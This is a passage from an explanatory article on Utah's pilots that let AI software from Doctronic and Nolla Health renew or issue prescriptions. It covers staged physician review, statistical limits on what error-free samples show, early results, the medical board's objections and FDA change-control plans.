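Every prescription carries a licensed clinician's name, even if no clinician has looked at it. The office says in its answers that licensing standards for these clinicians are "untouched", but in Doctronic's agreement the licensing division promises not to act against clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals they left to the software. An injured patient could still sue, but the state has given up one way of holding the clinician responsible. Holland & Knight describe similar relief for some of Nolla's clinicians.

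### The three stages

| Physicians' review | Doctronic, as signed | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, reviewed weekly |
| A sample | 5–10% each month | At least 10% each month |

Two physicians review each case in Nolla's first stage, according to the office and Holland & Knight, though HealthDay mentions one. To move to the next stage, Nolla's software must agree with the reviewers in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients for whom it must not prescribe. The office then decides whether to approve the move.

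Doctronic's agreement lists the rates the company must measure, including how often its AI's decisions match physicians', but sets no pass mark for any of them. The office's director can amend the company's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division, so the stages can change almost as easily as an internal policy.

### What a stage without errors would show

Suppose reviewers find no errors in Nolla's first 100 cases. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean record less likely still. Solving for p gives

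p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The bound is about 3% for 100 cases and about 0.6% for 500, so a perfect first stage would be compatible with three wrong prescriptions in every hundred. Nolla also doesn't need a perfect first stage. Agreement of 95% would mean five disagreements in 100 cases, and the upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 10%.

The rule on hard stops allows no misses, but it is checked against fewer cases. If 20 of the first 100 people should be refused and the software refuses all 20, its true miss rate for such people could still be as high as 14%.

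Rare harms are the hardest to find. If the software seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients would be harmed. It would harm about ten of the next 10,000. Reviewers checking a random 10% would see one of those ten cases on average, and about a third of the time they would see none. Nolla must also have physicians review every reported harm, which helps if patients realise the prescription caused it.

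Patients who join in the app's first weeks may also be younger or healthier than those who join once it is well known, and very few may have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13. Results from adults would be only indirect evidence about teenagers.

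Reviewers also miss some errors. If they notice only half, the two bounds double, to about 6% and 1.2%. A second physician helps only if the two tend to miss different things, and both work from the same file as the software. If a patient does not yet know that she is pregnant, the software and both physicians may agree on a cream she should not use. This kind of mistake doesn't lower agreement rates, but following up with patients can reveal it, and Nolla's weekly check-ins could provide some of that evidence.

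Fadul points out that Nolla tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the system agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests. That is useful evidence, and far more than 100 patients can supply, but the company ran the tests itself and measured agreement with doctors rather than patient outcomes.

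### Doctronic's results so far

About three months after the launch, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in each case where its system and a physician disagreed, and it rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later stages.

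Over the five months covered by later results, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget. At those rates, physicians would disagree with about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests. In the third stage, a 10% sample would include six or seven of those, and the rest would go out without a physician seeing them. An agreement rate of 91% would be too low for Nolla to leave its first stage.

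Reviewers may disagree with the software even when it has made no mistake. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. This is reassuring, but similar agreement rates can hide differences in how serious the disagreements are. Two physicians might differ over whether a blood test can wait a month, while the software might overlook a dangerous drug interaction. Independent physicians could check for this by judging the disputed cases without knowing which answer came from the software. The presentation says an outside evaluation had begun.

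The system also erred towards caution. Reviewers thought that 31% of the cases it referred to a physician did not need referral. If the system's task is to find people who can safely have a renewal, these are false negatives. They take up patients' time and add to physicians' work, but during a trial they are much better than approving unsafe renewals.

The office has since tightened the first stage. Physicians originally had to check 250 prescriptions of any kind, but now they must check 250 in each group of drugs before that group can advance. Under the original rule, the first 250 patients might have included only ten on blood thinners, and ten cases without an error leave an upper bound of 26% on the error rate. If 250 cases are free of errors, the upper bound falls to 1.2%. Doctronic's list has at least nine classes of drug, so if each counts as a group, physicians will check at least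 2,250 renewals in advance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, which treats headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office considered whether to require access to patients' health records, and the presentation to the board lists better record requirements among the changes to the pilot. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the office extended it.

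### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions and ask whether the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient might stay on the wrong dose for months or years.

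The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the office and the licensing division replied that a physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the board's role is advisory. They also criticised the 11 members who signed the letter for acting outside a public meeting.

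The state's reply addresses the demand for an immediate suspension better than the board's objection. The board was mainly worried about renewals without a physician, which the pilot is meant to allow eventually. While physicians approve everything, the pilot is safer but saves them little work, so the state can't learn much about the pilot's main benefit without taking more risk.

Doctronic argues that the present system is also dangerous. In its proposal, the company says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that 125,000 Americans a year die preventable deaths because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Expired prescriptions account for only some of those deaths. But the board described how a careful physician handles a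 renewal, and it is fairer to compare Doctronic's system with what physicians usually do.

The company also cites a study in which its system and clinicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Doctronic staff co-wrote the study, which did not test renewals.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has objected to both pilots. It was concerned about missing clinical context in the Doctronic pilot and about who would be accountable. After Nolla's launch, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI tools practising medicine alone should meet the same high standards as people, and "I don't think they can meet that burden". Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, replied that the likely side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling. That is a good reason to start with acne, but it is a weaker argument for prescribing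 birth control, which Nolla is also exploring. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law who sits on the state's own advisory group, has warned about accountability and about the pilots' scope gradually expanding.

The board has gained some influence since April. It now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office, and Nolla met the board before the state approved its pilot. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the office has also brought in outside evaluators. The office may need them, because the state told the board it had about 40 new proposals to assess.

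### How the FDA handles planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. It authorises each device for an intended use, which covers what the device does and which patients it is for. A significant change normally requires a new application. Since 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists specific future changes, explains how it will test each one and what result the test must show, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

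Such a plan might allow the manufacturer of acne software authorised for adults to retrain the model on new photographs, provided accuracy stayed above a set level for every skin tone. Treating 13-year-olds would probably need a new application, because they would be a new group of patients.

Utah's agreements set out how human review will shrink, but they are much vaguer about changes to the software. Under its agreement, Doctronic is expected to update its system regularly and use clinical outcomes in training, but the agreement has no rule returning an updated system to an earlier stage. Physicians might check 250 renewals by one version and then stop checking renewals in advance when a different version is in use. An FDA-style plan would fill this gap by stating which updates need new tests.

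The FDA does not appear to have approved or opposed either pilot. It has said it has not authorised any AI chatbot and intends to take a restrained approach, according to an Associated Press report summarised in The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*. Holland & Knight note that Utah cannot waive federal law, so the FDA could still decide that such software is a device that needs its authorisation.
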